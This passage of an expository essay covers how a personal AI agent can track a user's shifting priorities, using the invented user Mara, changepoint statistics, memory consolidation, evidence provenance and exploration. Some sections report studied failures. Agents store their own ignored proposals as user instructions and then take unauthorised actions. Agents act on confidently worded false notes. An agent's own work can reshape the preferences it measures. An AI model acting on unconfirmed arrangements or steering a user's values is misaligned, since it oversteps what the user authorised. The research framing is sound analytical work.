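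In one of Parfit's examples, someone else has to enforce the commitment, as Mara's agent would. A young Russian nobleman plans to give away the land he will inherit, but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. Years later, he asks her to consent. Pettigrew notes that, for Parfit, releasing someone from a promise requires a strong psychological connection to the self who received it, so the older man may not be able to release his wife from hers. If that is right, Mara's agent could have reason to refuse her in April. But Parfit also thinks that forcing people to act in their own long-term interest can wrongly infringe their autonomy. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says that philosophers have hardly considered what changing values mean for autonomy.

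A gentler commitment would be a waiting period, such as a week, before Mara could cancel her study evenings. But with the discounting figures used earlier, she would choose the exam only if the free month were more than about ten weeks away, so a week's wait wouldn't change her decision. It would mainly prevent impulsive cancellations.

### Which changes are legitimate?

If neither the earlier nor the later self can settle the matter, the agent could look at how the change came about. In the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on the process, not on whether the new values are good. A change is more legitimate if the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

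Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. The first seeks it out and learns to appreciate it. The second joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil a love of jazz. The third keeps getting jazz videos from a recommender system and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers the first change legitimate, the second illegitimate and the third ambiguous. Mara's case would be similar to the third if her agent had kept offering grant work on her study evenings. She could have refused every time, but she might never have noticed that she was choosing between grant work and studying.

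The duty not to prevent legitimate change is a reason for an agent not to protect the January goal indefinitely. Ammann also worries that explicit measures narrow people's attention, as grades can draw students away from curiosity. If Mara's agent measured her professional growth in hours of study, it could overlook how much she was learning from running her first big hiring round.

A change in priorities can be legitimate even if the user can't easily stop it, since people sometimes choose such changes, as Ulysses did when he asked to be tied to the mast. It is also hard for an agent to judge how much of a change the user directed. Mara's colleagues, her workload and the agent itself all affected her behavior in April, and the agent can't separate their effects using a log of her clicks.

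Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that it isn't obvious where to draw the line. They first consider serving informed preferences, meaning what Mara would want if she knew more or thought harder. This works if she dropped the certification because of a mistake, such as believing the exam had been cancelled. It doesn't work if her values changed, because neither version of her is better informed. They also object to adding up the preferences of different selves, because it is unclear how to weight them and because this ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

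Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should aim to meet the standards of their role, here that of a good assistant, and use preferences as information about how to do so. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what a person wants. It respects the values behind a request and lets them develop without manipulating or restricting them. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without taking a position on which is best.

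This explains how the agent should think better than what it should do next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they have no definitive list of standards and that society will have to decide on them. They suggest training assistants on people's judgements of good assistance, but training on some of those judgements may reward the influence it is meant to prevent, as training on approval ratings can. An agent also can't easily stay agnostic when managing a calendar, because it must either keep Mara's evenings free, which favours studying, or release them, which favours whatever comes along.

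### What the agent should do about the certification

Most of these writers were not thinking of AI agents, so the table applies their positions to Mara's case. Stigler and Becker's position tries to explain behaviour, and the actions listed beside it are what an agent would try if they were right.

| Position | If Mara has changed her mind | If she still wants it but keeps slipping |
|---|---|---|
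| Present desires only | Drop the goal | Help her study, especially if she regrets slipping |
| Equal weight for her whole life | Compare how strong and lasting her wishes are, including past ones | Help her study |
| Bykvist | Support the life she would value more while living it | Probably help her study |
| Pettigrew | Continue if January's weight is above one third | Help her study, since both selves favour it |
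| Stigler and Becker | Check whether the cost has risen instead | Make studying cheaper |
| Ammann | Accept the change if she directed it | Help, but leave her free to change her mind |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Let her values develop | Help her act on her values |

In the right-hand column, where Mara still wants the certificate, nearly all the positions support helping her get it, even on an evening when she doesn't feel like working toward it. They disagree more about what to do if she has really changed her mind. Under equal weighting or Pettigrew's rule, the agent could continue because of what she wanted in January. Under Bykvist's view, it could continue without counting her January preferences at all, if she would value her life with the certificate more than her life without it. It therefore makes sense for the agent to find out first which case applies, since it may not need to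 choose between the theories.

None of the positions supports treating the skipped evenings as proof of a new priority. So the agent should keep a record of the January goal, with its date and Mara's reasons for it, and mark the goal as doubtful. It should also avoid filling the study evenings with other work, because that could cause the change it is trying to detect. These steps take little effort and are easy to reverse.

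A deadline can force the agent to choose between a user's earlier and current priorities. If registration for Mara's September exam closes on 30 April, an agent that does nothing has in effect chosen leisure, and one that registers her has spent her money on a goal she may have abandoned. Asking her is the natural solution, but her answer will reflect her priorities in April and may depend on how the agent words the question.

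## How can an agent update its model without asking?

Asking takes up the user's time, so an agent has to update most of its beliefs from what it observes. If it reacts to every unusual week, it will rearrange Mara's queue around a budget crisis that is over by Friday. But if it waits until it is certain, it will keep grants at the top long after hiring has become more important.

Statisticians have studied this trade-off for decades, and their methods work on any stream of numbers, such as the share of Mara's tasks that concern grants. These methods detect changes in behaviour, so they are most reliable when the agent hasn't influenced that behaviour. (Separating the two is the subject of the next section.)

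### Windows and half-lives

A sliding window counts only the most recent weeks. If a window contains n tasks and the true share of grant tasks is p, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose Mara completes 20 tasks a week and the true share is 0.3. A two-week window has a standard error of about 0.07, so an estimate of 0.2 or 0.4 would be unremarkable, and tasks could swap places in the queue even if her priorities hadn't changed. A twelve-week window reduces the error to about 0.03, but old priorities would affect the estimate for months.

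Exponential decay reduces the weight of old evidence gradually. With a half-life of h weeks, an observation has the weight

2^(−age/h)

A four-week half-life gives about the same random error as a twelve-week window. The table shows the average estimate after Mara's share for grants falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

| Weeks since the change | Two-week window | Twelve-week window | Four-week half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
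| 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Decay starts to reflect a change sooner than the long window does, but takes longer to reflect it fully. Neither method has a setting that suits every belief, since a half-life that works for Mara's travel plans would be far too short for her career plans. One response is to give each proposition its own decay score, as the General User Model does.

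### Finding the moment of change

Windows and half-lives discard evidence at a fixed rate, whether or not anything has changed, while a change detector keeps old evidence until newer evidence conflicts with it. The cumulative sum method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up departures from the usual level, so several moderately unusual weeks can count as much as one extreme week.

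Suppose Mara usually does 12 grant tasks a week and the agent wants to notice a fall of four or more. It allows for half that amount, two tasks, as ordinary variation, and each week it calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 10 − xₜ)

where xₜ is the number of grant tasks that week. The total S rises only in weeks with fewer than 10 grant tasks, and it never drops below zero. When it reaches a threshold, here 8, the agent concludes that the priority has changed. These are invented counts for Mara's switch:

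| Week | Grant tasks out of 20 | 10 − xₜ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, week 1 | 13 | −3 | 0 |
| March, week 2 | 11 | −1 | 0 |
| March, week 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| March, week 4 | 12 | −2 | 0 |
| April, week 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| April, week 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the second week of April. The total was last at zero at the end of March, which suggests the change happened around then. The agent can therefore base its new estimate on April alone. That gives 9 tasks out of 40, or 0.225, while a twelve-week window would still give more than 0.5.

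If each task independently had a 60% chance of being about grants, chance would trigger this alarm about once in 40 years. An agent that kept 200 such totals would still get about five false alarms a year. Real weeks also vary more than this calculation assumes. A budget crisis that left Mara time for only two grant tasks would add 8 to the total and trigger the alarm by itself. A threshold of 12 would prevent any single week from triggering the alarm from a total of zero, but it would delay the April alarm by a week. Small changes are also hard to detect. If Mara's usual number of grant tasks fell from 12 to 10 a week, the total would have no steady tendency to rise.

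Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, let the data determine the length of the window, so nobody has to guess how quickly things change. Their method, ADWIN, adds each new observation to the window, then splits the window at every possible point and compares the average before the split with the average after it. If any two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the oldest observations until none do. In the basic version, the threshold is

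√(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of observations on each side of the split, n is their sum, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm.

With δ at 0.05 and 13 weeks of data from before April, the threshold for a split at the start of April is 0.52 after one week and 0.38 after two. Mara's share has changed by 0.4, so ADWIN also reacts in the second week. But it keeps about 110 of the 260 older tasks, because the difference then no longer exceeds the threshold. Its estimate is still 0.49 that week and 0.39 a week later. A change of 0.1 would never cross the threshold with this much earlier data. The guarantee against false alarms makes ADWIN slow for someone who completes only 20 tasks a week.

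### Estimating the probability of a change

A detector that only raises an alarm gives the agent nothing to act on until the alarm comes. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate the probability of each possible run length, meaning the time since the last change. For each new observation, the algorithm

1. predicts the observation under every run length, using only the data since that supposed change
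2. multiplies each run length's probability by the probability it gave to what actually happened
3. moves a fraction H of the total to a run length of zero, in case a change has just occurred, and adds one to the other run lengths
4. rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

Suppose the agent expects a change every 26 weeks on average, so H is 1/26, and 156 of Mara's 260 tasks before April concerned grants. If her priorities haven't changed, the chance of exactly 5 grant tasks in the first week of April is about 0.0018. If they have just changed and every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely, the chance is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is 26 times as high. This count moves the odds of a change that week from 25 to 1 against to about even. After a second week with 4 grant tasks, the probability of a change is above 99%.

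An agent that sees even odds of a change in priorities can make a small adjustment, such as moving one hiring message near the top of the queue while leaving the grant drafts where they are. Adams and MacKay also let H depend on the time since the last change, and a developer could make it depend on the calendar date as well. If the grant deadline was 31 March, the agent might start April with H at one half, and a single week would raise the probability of a change to about 96%.

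Adams and MacKay tested the method on data such as 4,050 measurements from drilling a well, and the changes it estimated matched abrupt shifts in the readings. Mara would need about four years to produce that many tasks. The method also assumes each period is unrelated to the ones before it. If Mara returned to grants in October, the agent would learn about them from scratch, even though it had useful notes from January.

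### Trying neglected tasks again

These detectors need data about the thing that has changed, which the agent lacks if it has stopped drafting hiring documents. Researchers study this kind of problem as a bandit, in which a system repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a reward only for the one it picked. A common method picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + c·√(ln N / n)

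where n is the number of times the system has tried that option, N is the total number of tries, and c determines how much it explores. The second term is a bonus for options it knows little about.

A discounted bandit also gives old tries less weight over time. With a four-week half-life, 16 hiring drafts from January count as two after twelve weeks. The exploration bonus for hiring nearly triples, and eventually the agent tries another hiring draft. Forgetting removes stale evidence and increases exploration, though each try takes some of Mara's attention.

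*Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) applies the run-length calculation to rewards. The system becomes less certain when the rewards suggest a change, whereas discounting makes it less certain at a fixed rate. If the agent assumes that all of Mara's priorities change together, a less enthusiastic response to grant drafts would also be a reason to try hiring tasks.

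### Modelling change instead of discarding data

Old evidence can remain useful after a person changes. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, studied more than 100 million film ratings by about half a million Netflix customers and tried giving older ratings less weight, at various rates of exponential decay. Predictions improved as the decay slowed and were best with no decay, even though customers' tastes and use of the rating scale changed over the years.

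Koren's alternative was to keep every rating and model the change. In the simplest version, a customer's general tendency to rate films high or low on a given day is

usual level + gradual trend + that day's deviation

The last term accounts for unusual days in the past data. If someone gave unusually high ratings one evening, the model assigns the difference to that evening and leaves the person's usual level unchanged. The term can't predict a future day, because that day's deviation isn't known yet. Among simple models that ignored individual taste in films, adding the gradual trend reduced the typical error from 0.977 to 0.973 stars, and adding the daily term reduced it to 0.961. In the full model, accounting for time reduced the error from 0.891 to 0.880 stars.

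An agent could handle Mara's budget crisis in the same way, by recording a deviation for that week without changing its estimate of her usual priorities. Koren's finding about decay is less likely to apply. Old ratings helped partly because they revealed which films were alike across many customers, and an agent with one user has no other users' data to compare. Customers can also like any number of films, while Mara's priorities compete with one another. The study is still a good reason to keep old data, but it only weakly supports giving January the same weight as April.

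### How language-model agents rewrite their memory

A language-model agent often keeps its user model as text notes and updates it by rewriting them, which researchers call consolidation. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a new version of Dreaming, a background process that reads a user's past conversations and writes ChatGPT's memory from them. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as a request to remember something.

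OpenAI tests memory on three abilities. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new system scored 82.8% on recalling facts, up from 67.9% in 2025; 71.3% on following preferences, up from 31.4% in an earlier version; and 75.1% on staying current, up from 52.2% in 2025. The correct answers in the last test depend on how much time has passed, so the test doesn't establish how well Dreaming would detect Mara's move from grants to hiring.

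Developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform can run a similar process. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that reads an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates and replaces outdated or contradicted entries with "the latest value". The job leaves the old store unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The comparison would show a change such as "grants first" becoming "hiring first". But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says developers can also let dreaming update memory automatically, in which case nobody might review the changes.

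With a limit of 100 sessions, one dream covers only five days if Mara's agent runs 20 times a day and each run is a session. Information from earlier sessions reaches the new store only through the existing notes, so the process can't check a belief formed in January against what Mara did that month unless the developer selects those sessions again.

Repeated rewriting can also damage notes that were correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds.

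More capable models had the same problem in a longer test. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. When it managed its own notes, its score rose to 80% but had fallen to 68% by step 400. Agents that could choose whether to summarise mostly kept the raw records, and they were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise.

Zhang and colleagues studied lessons about tasks, which stay true, whereas a user model has to change. But one cause they identified, that summaries tended to lose the conditions under which a lesson applied, could easily affect user models too. "Mara puts grants first until the March deadline" could become "Mara puts grants first", and the agent would then have no reason to doubt it in April. Their results support keeping the raw records and summarising less often, although a long-running agent's records will eventually become too large to read in full.

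### Beliefs with evidence, scope and status

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, designed a format that preserves such conditions. Each record has four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status. The status is active, superseded if a later preference has replaced it, or retracted if the user has asked the assistant to stop using it. For Mara, a record might read:

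*Grants come before other work | evidence: messages 12 and 31 | scope: until the March deadline | status: superseded*

A small language model, which Lu and colleagues call the writer, reads the user's history and the current request and produces only the records that matter for that request. A separate agent then uses these records to answer or act. When the history or the request changes, the writer starts again from the original history, so mistakes in one set of records don't carry over to the next, unlike in a system that keeps rewriting its own notes.

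Lu and colleagues tested the system with one agent using a Qwen model and another using a DeepSeek model. PersonaMem-v2 is a multiple-choice test of personalised answers, and some questions involve changed preferences. VitaBench 2.0 is Chen and colleagues' benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, and its scores here are the share of tasks the agent completed in all four attempts.

| What the agent received | PersonaMem-v2, Qwen | PersonaMem-v2, DeepSeek | VitaBench, Qwen | VitaBench, DeepSeek |
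|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 44.6% | 26.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Best other memory system | 48.9% | 43.8% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% |

HabitusMem did better than the other memory systems. Its records on PersonaMem-v2 were about 60 times shorter than the full history, but the full history still gave better answers on that test. On VitaBench with Qwen, the two differed by one task out of 771.

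The record format explains only a small part of the improvement. On PersonaMem-v2, it added 1.3 points with Qwen and 1.9 with DeepSeek over a version that wrote plain text. Removing the training examples that taught the writer to revise old beliefs raised accuracy with Qwen and lowered it with DeepSeek, by about one point at most. Most of the benefit came from training the writer to use the current request. When the writer didn't see the request, accuracy with Qwen fell to 40.0%, lower than with no memory.

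This dependence on a request is a problem for a background agent, which often acts without one. A developer could instead give the writer the event that woke the agent, such as an email from a job candidate. But that email would not show whether Mara now puts hiring ahead of grants, and Lu and colleagues did not test the system on such events.

In a set of controlled questions, the agents answered 9 out of 10 correctly when a preference had been superseded, but only 1 or 2 out of 10 when it had been retracted, even though the writer had marked every retraction. Chao and colleagues found that LightMem, by contrast, seldom marked old entries as outdated.

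### Rare priorities, exceptional weeks and repeated guesses

A lasting priority can leave little evidence. Suppose Mara writes a safety report every November and considers it the most important document of the year. With a four-week half-life, last year's work on it has 1/8,192 of its original weight when the next report is due. Consolidation can also weaken the evidence. *Use and Disuse (2026)* follows an agent's memory of moving a remote control in a simulated home. The agent first recorded where it had put the remote control, then kept only an entry in a list of completed tasks, and finally lost the details.

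An agent could avoid this by counting the times the user had reason to act on a priority and didn't, instead of the days since she last did. Ten months without a safety report are no evidence against the priority if no report was due, but it would be evidence if Mara ignored the November deadline. The agent would need to know when a priority should have affected her behaviour, which is easy for an annual report but hard for a goal such as supporting junior staff.

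The newest evidence can also be an exception, which at first looks the same as a lasting change. A rule that keeps the latest value would replace Mara's long-standing priorities with those of her budget crisis. Koren's model can separate one strange day from a customer's usual behaviour because it has data from before and after that day, but an agent has to act during the crisis. The agent can put the new priority first for now, keep the old one on record with its evidence, and decide between them after more weeks have passed. The drawback of waiting is that a lasting change will look temporary for a while.

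Consolidation can also turn the agent's own guess into a recorded fact. Suppose Mara opens a grant email first one morning, and the agent notes that she may be prioritizing grants. In a later run, the agent prepares a grant draft because of that note and records that the draft fits her priorities. When it next consolidates its memory, it finds two entries that agree and may record the guess as fact, even though the second entry came from the first.

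An agent that counts its own restatements of a belief as new evidence can become much too confident in it. If the original observation favours the belief by 1.5 to 1, an agent that started with even odds should be 60% confident. Counting nine restatements in its notes raises the odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and its confidence to 98%. Deleting the first note would leave the others in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents (2026)* examines this process for lessons about tasks. A stored lesson affects what the agent does, and the agent then writes new lessons from the results, so deleting the original lesson isn't enough by itself.

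An agent can guard against this by tracing every belief to the original observations and counting each observation once. HabitusMem's evidence field supports this check, but when Lu and colleagues prepared its training examples, they enforced only the format of the records, not their accuracy. A developer would therefore still need to verify the citations. Even a correct citation can mislead if it points to Mara's approval of a draft that the agent chose to write.

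## How can an agent separate the user's choices from its own influence?

Faster updating helps only if the new data reflect what the user wants. In the earlier example, the agent's own grant work pushes its estimate from a correct 0.2 towards 0.5. With weekly relearning, the estimate comes within 0.05 of 0.5 after four weeks. With daily relearning, that could take four days if Mara responded to the agent's work at once. A change detector could make this worse by treating the rise as a real change and discarding the older data, which were closer to the truth because the agent had influenced them less.

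*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends prioritizing recent feedback because tastes change, but also warns that implicit feedback tends to reinforce what people already do. To follow both pieces of advice, an agent needs to distinguish its own influence from the user's choices.

### Recording where evidence came from

The simplest step is to label each piece of evidence as begun by the user, prompted by the agent, or produced by the agent. If Mara writes a job advert from a blank page, she began it, but if she approves an advert that the agent drafted, the agent prompted her approval. The draft itself was produced by the agent and is no evidence of what she wants. Most of the feedback that Shao and colleagues describe for Coco, such as editing a draft or dismissing a suggestion, is prompted by the agent.

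An approval should count for less the more often Mara would approve even if the agent's belief that grants come first were wrong. Suppose she approves 90% of good grant drafts when grants come first and 80% when they don't. One approval then favours the belief by only 1.125 to 1 (0.9/0.8). Suppose she also starts grant work herself on 60% of days when grants come first and on 20% when they don't. Starting it favours the belief by 3 to 1, which is as much evidence as nine or ten approvals. An approval should therefore get about 0.1 times the weight of her starting the work herself. A rejection is more informative than an approval, at 2 to 1 against the belief.

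The table applies these weights to an invented month.

| Origin | Grant entries | Hiring entries | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begun by Mara | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Prompted by the agent, approved by Mara | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Produced by the agent | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw total | 24 | 7 | |
| Weighted total | 3 | 6.1 | |

Hiring ranks first at any approval weight below 0.44, so the agent doesn't need an exact weight. Prompted evidence still deserves some weight. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people's behaviour was a better predictor of which help they wanted than their own statements were, and it recommends learning from the suggestions they accept.

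Current agents often lose track of whether the user agreed to something or the agent only proposed it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a standing arrangement, such as declining all cold sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without responding. When a matching case comes up weeks later, the assistant should act on the arrangement if the user accepted it and ask if the user never responded. Across four models and six memory conditions, no combination of model and memory condition handled both versions correctly in more than 23% of pairs.

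Two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, did no better. When they kept an ignored proposal in memory, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time. Mara's agent could likewise suggest putting grants first, get no answer, and later mistake its own suggestion for her instruction.

In these tests, a DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on got 7% of pairs right when it received only the proposals, and 73% when it also received a note on whether the user had accepted each one. A Gemini model stayed near zero even with the notes. Chen and colleagues then added a check before consequential actions and a ledger that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. With one memory system, the check and ledger cut unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% for DeepSeek and from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model.

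But a written label may not change what a model does. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave five older models a false note that a user named Alice had administrator rights. The models mostly acted on the note when it was phrased confidently, whatever source it cited, and were much more cautious when it included the word "probably". Marking a confident note as unverified reduced wrong decisions for some models but had no effect on two. Two commercial memory products turned every tentative remark in the test into a confident statement. Kwon recommends keeping the original wording and checking important decisions against a second source. For Mara's agent, calculating the weights in ordinary code would be safer than relying on the model to take the labels into account.

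The language model that summarises the evidence shouldn't assign the source labels either. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that the sources a memory writer attaches can omit relevant evidence. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) have the surrounding software record each source and give a summarised claim no more authority than its least trusted source. They designed this rule to stop attackers from planting instructions in memory, but it is too strict for estimating priorities, because a statement from Mara would lose authority whenever a summary combined it with an agreeing note from the agent. Xu and colleagues also rank a user's confirmation near the top of their scale. That makes sense for permission to send a draft but not for evidence of priorities, so an agent should store permissions and evidence of priorities separately.

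An agent can keep the sources of its memories without making them less useful. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) required every stored claim to cite the passages that support it. Their system scored 48.3 on a test of memory for long conversations, and the next best scored 40.7. However, the test didn't involve evidence that the agent had prompted. To label that evidence, an agent also needs a record of what each belief later led it to do. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists such a record among the requirements for accountable memory.

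### Correcting for how often the agent offered each task

Labels don't correct for the agent offering some kinds of draft more often than others. Suppose the agent offers Mara 100 drafts, one at a time, 90 for grants and 10 for hiring. She accepts 45 grant drafts and 8 hiring drafts. The raw counts favour grants by more than five to one, but she accepts only 50% of the grant drafts, compared with 80% of the hiring drafts.

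Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, generalise this correction. The propensity, p, is the probability that the system observes a given outcome, y. The estimate divides each observed outcome by its propensity:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ y/p

where N is the number of occasions. For grants this gives 45/0.9/100 = 0.5, and for hiring 8/0.1/100 = 0.8. Something the agent offers a tenth of the time appears a tenth as often in the log, and counting each appearance ten times makes up for it. The correction by Ensign and colleagues achieves a similar balance by discarding records.

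The price is a larger random error. The standard error of the hiring rate is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13

compared with 0.05 for grants. With only ten cases, an exact 95% interval for hiring runs from about 0.44 to 0.97, so Mara might accept hiring drafts no more often than grant drafts. The formula as written does even worse, with a standard error of about 0.27, because the number of hiring offers also varies by chance. Schnabel and colleagues describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights instead. Here it reduces to the plain acceptance rate and its smaller error.

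One test of the method used song ratings from Yahoo. People had chosen which songs to rate, but some also rated ten songs picked at random, which provided a fair test. Weighting reduced the average squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a simulated coat shop, the improvement was smaller, from 1.20 to 1.09. Estimating the propensities for the songs required some of the random ratings, so the larger improvement still depended on a few ratings of songs that users had not chosen themselves.

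If the agent never offers hiring drafts, their propensity is zero and the method fails because there are no reactions to weight. An agent could search for other signs of need, as Coco does with missed opportunities, but this would add new evidence rather than correct the existing data. Very small propensities are nearly as bad, since one acceptance of something offered 1% of the time would count as a hundred. Schnabel and colleagues suggest that overestimating small propensities can help, since it reduces noise at the expense of some bias.

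An agent that always drafts for its top-ranked task has propensities of only one and zero. A language model that picks a task by reasoning about it doesn't produce a known probability. Developers could fix both problems by having ordinary software make some choices at random and log their probabilities. Those probabilities must also reflect the circumstances of each choice. If the agent offered hiring drafts only when a candidate was about to withdraw, the rate of 0.8 would apply only to those emergencies.

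Acceptance also shows only what Mara does with an offer. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) compares outcomes with and without a recommendation, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that Mara works on a task whenever she accepts a draft for it, and that the agent also logs what she does without one:

| | With a draft | Without a draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
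| Grant work | 45 of 90 (0.5) | 1 of 10 (0.1) | 0.4 |
| Hiring work | 8 of 10 (0.8) | 54 of 90 (0.6) | 0.2 |

The differences estimate the agent's influence. The rates without a draft are closer to Mara's unaided priorities, but not quite the same, because whenever she had no hiring draft, she had a grant draft competing for her time.

### Varying what the agent offers

Exploration gives neglected options a chance, and large platforms have measured its drawbacks. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-week experiment on the video service Facebook Watch. Exploratory videos made up about 6% of what some users saw. Separately, the team varied whether the recommender learned from reactions to such videos.

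| Exploratory videos shown | Recommender learned from them | Change in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

The group with both also formed 3.5% more strong connections, meaning repeated engagement with the same creator.

The benefits of exploration may take longer to appear than its costs. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared two models on a short-video platform, one trained on data from a system that explored and the other on data from a system that didn't. Neither model explored during the comparison. Users were more satisfied with the model that had learned from exploration, and its advantage kept growing over three months. In a separate six-week test, an exploring system led users to respond positively to 1.25% more topics and increased the number of satisfied daily users.

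These results apply only partly to Mara's agent. On Facebook Watch, some users put up with the exploratory videos while others benefited from the data. Mara would have to put up with all of the exploration herself, and only her agent would learn from it. Part of the gain in Su and colleagues' work also came from finding good videos among billions, whereas Mara's duties are few and known. The amount of history an agent has before it explores may matter too. In *Exploration on Demand* (2025), language models acting as judges preferred ten-item lists without exploration 62% of the time when a user had 10 past interactions, but preferred exploratory lists 61% of the time when the user had 50. Judgements by real users would be stronger evidence.

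A personal agent should vary only actions that Mara can undo in seconds, that nobody else sees and that let nothing expire. It could, for example, vary

- the order of two tasks with similar estimated priority
- which of two drafts it prepares, provided it sends neither
- which topic opens her morning summary.

It shouldn't experiment with sending messages, declining meetings, spending money or hiding anything that has a deadline.

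In the earlier queue example, the agent could use random ordering to separate Mara's choices from its own influence. It observed a share of 0.6 for grants with grants at the top and would have observed 0.2 with hiring there. If it chose the order by coin flip each week, the average would be 0.4, which is Mara's unaided share. The order would still influence her each week, and the effects would cancel out on average only if the top place helped both tasks equally. If it added 0.3 to grants and 0.1 to hiring, the average would be 0.5.

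It is also slow with one user. If the agent prepares ten drafts each working day and one is for hiring, it needs about 13 weeks to reduce the standard error of a 0.8 acceptance rate to 0.05. With three hiring drafts a day, it needs just over four weeks, but Mara has to look at many more drafts she may not want.

### Leaving the agent out

A holdout is a set of tasks, or a period, that the agent leaves alone for comparison. It can show whether Mara spends half her time on grants by choice or because of the agent. If she does 20 tasks a week and adjusts as soon as the agent's influence stops, a one-week holdout should contain about 10 grant tasks if her unaided share is half, and about 4 if it is a fifth. But if she adjusts only a quarter of the way each week, the holdout would contain 8 or 9 even if her unaided share is a fifth, which is too close to 10 to distinguish the two cases.

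Companies face the same problem with far more data. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. On social media, the effect of a ranking change on how many people visit daily takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the rest follows the same curve, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it. Some effects even reverse:

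| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules from its ranking | Activity higher after one month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

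The experts considered such reversals rare. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. A short holdout is therefore more likely to show the correct direction of the agent's influence than its correct size, though these studies measured activity on a platform, not users' priorities. Results from the first few days can also be misleading. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment in which a new start page reduced page views in the first week, but the effect had disappeared by the end of the third. Mara might spend her first days without the agent mostly catching up on chores it used to do, so those days are best left out of the comparison.

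In a week without help, she could lose hours to sorting and drafting, or miss a deadline. Leaving out a random tenth of her tasks would disrupt her less, but the agent's work on the rest would still affect how she spent her time. The developer also has to decide what replaces the agent, such as a queue in order of arrival, and this choice raises the same difficulty as defining natural preference shifts. *SQR* (2018), on online experiments, observes that most long holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and recommends them only when the goal is clear. Before a holdout, the agent should therefore identify a specific belief it is unsure about and decide what result would change it.

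The agent should get Mara's consent, because she relies on it and may assume it is watching for a deadline when it isn't. But telling her the exact dates could distort the result, since she might make a point of working on hiring that week. She could instead agree in advance to a limit, such as two days a month with urgent work excluded, and learn afterwards which days the agent chose. She would still notice if the agent were absent for a full week.

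Even a long holdout can't undo what the agent has already done. Mara would still have her funding newsletters and contacts, just as users on X kept following accounts. If six months of grant work has changed what she wants, she will keep choosing grants, and the holdout will correctly record a preference that the agent helped create. The holdout estimates what she would do if the agent stopped now, which may differ from what she would have wanted if it had never started.

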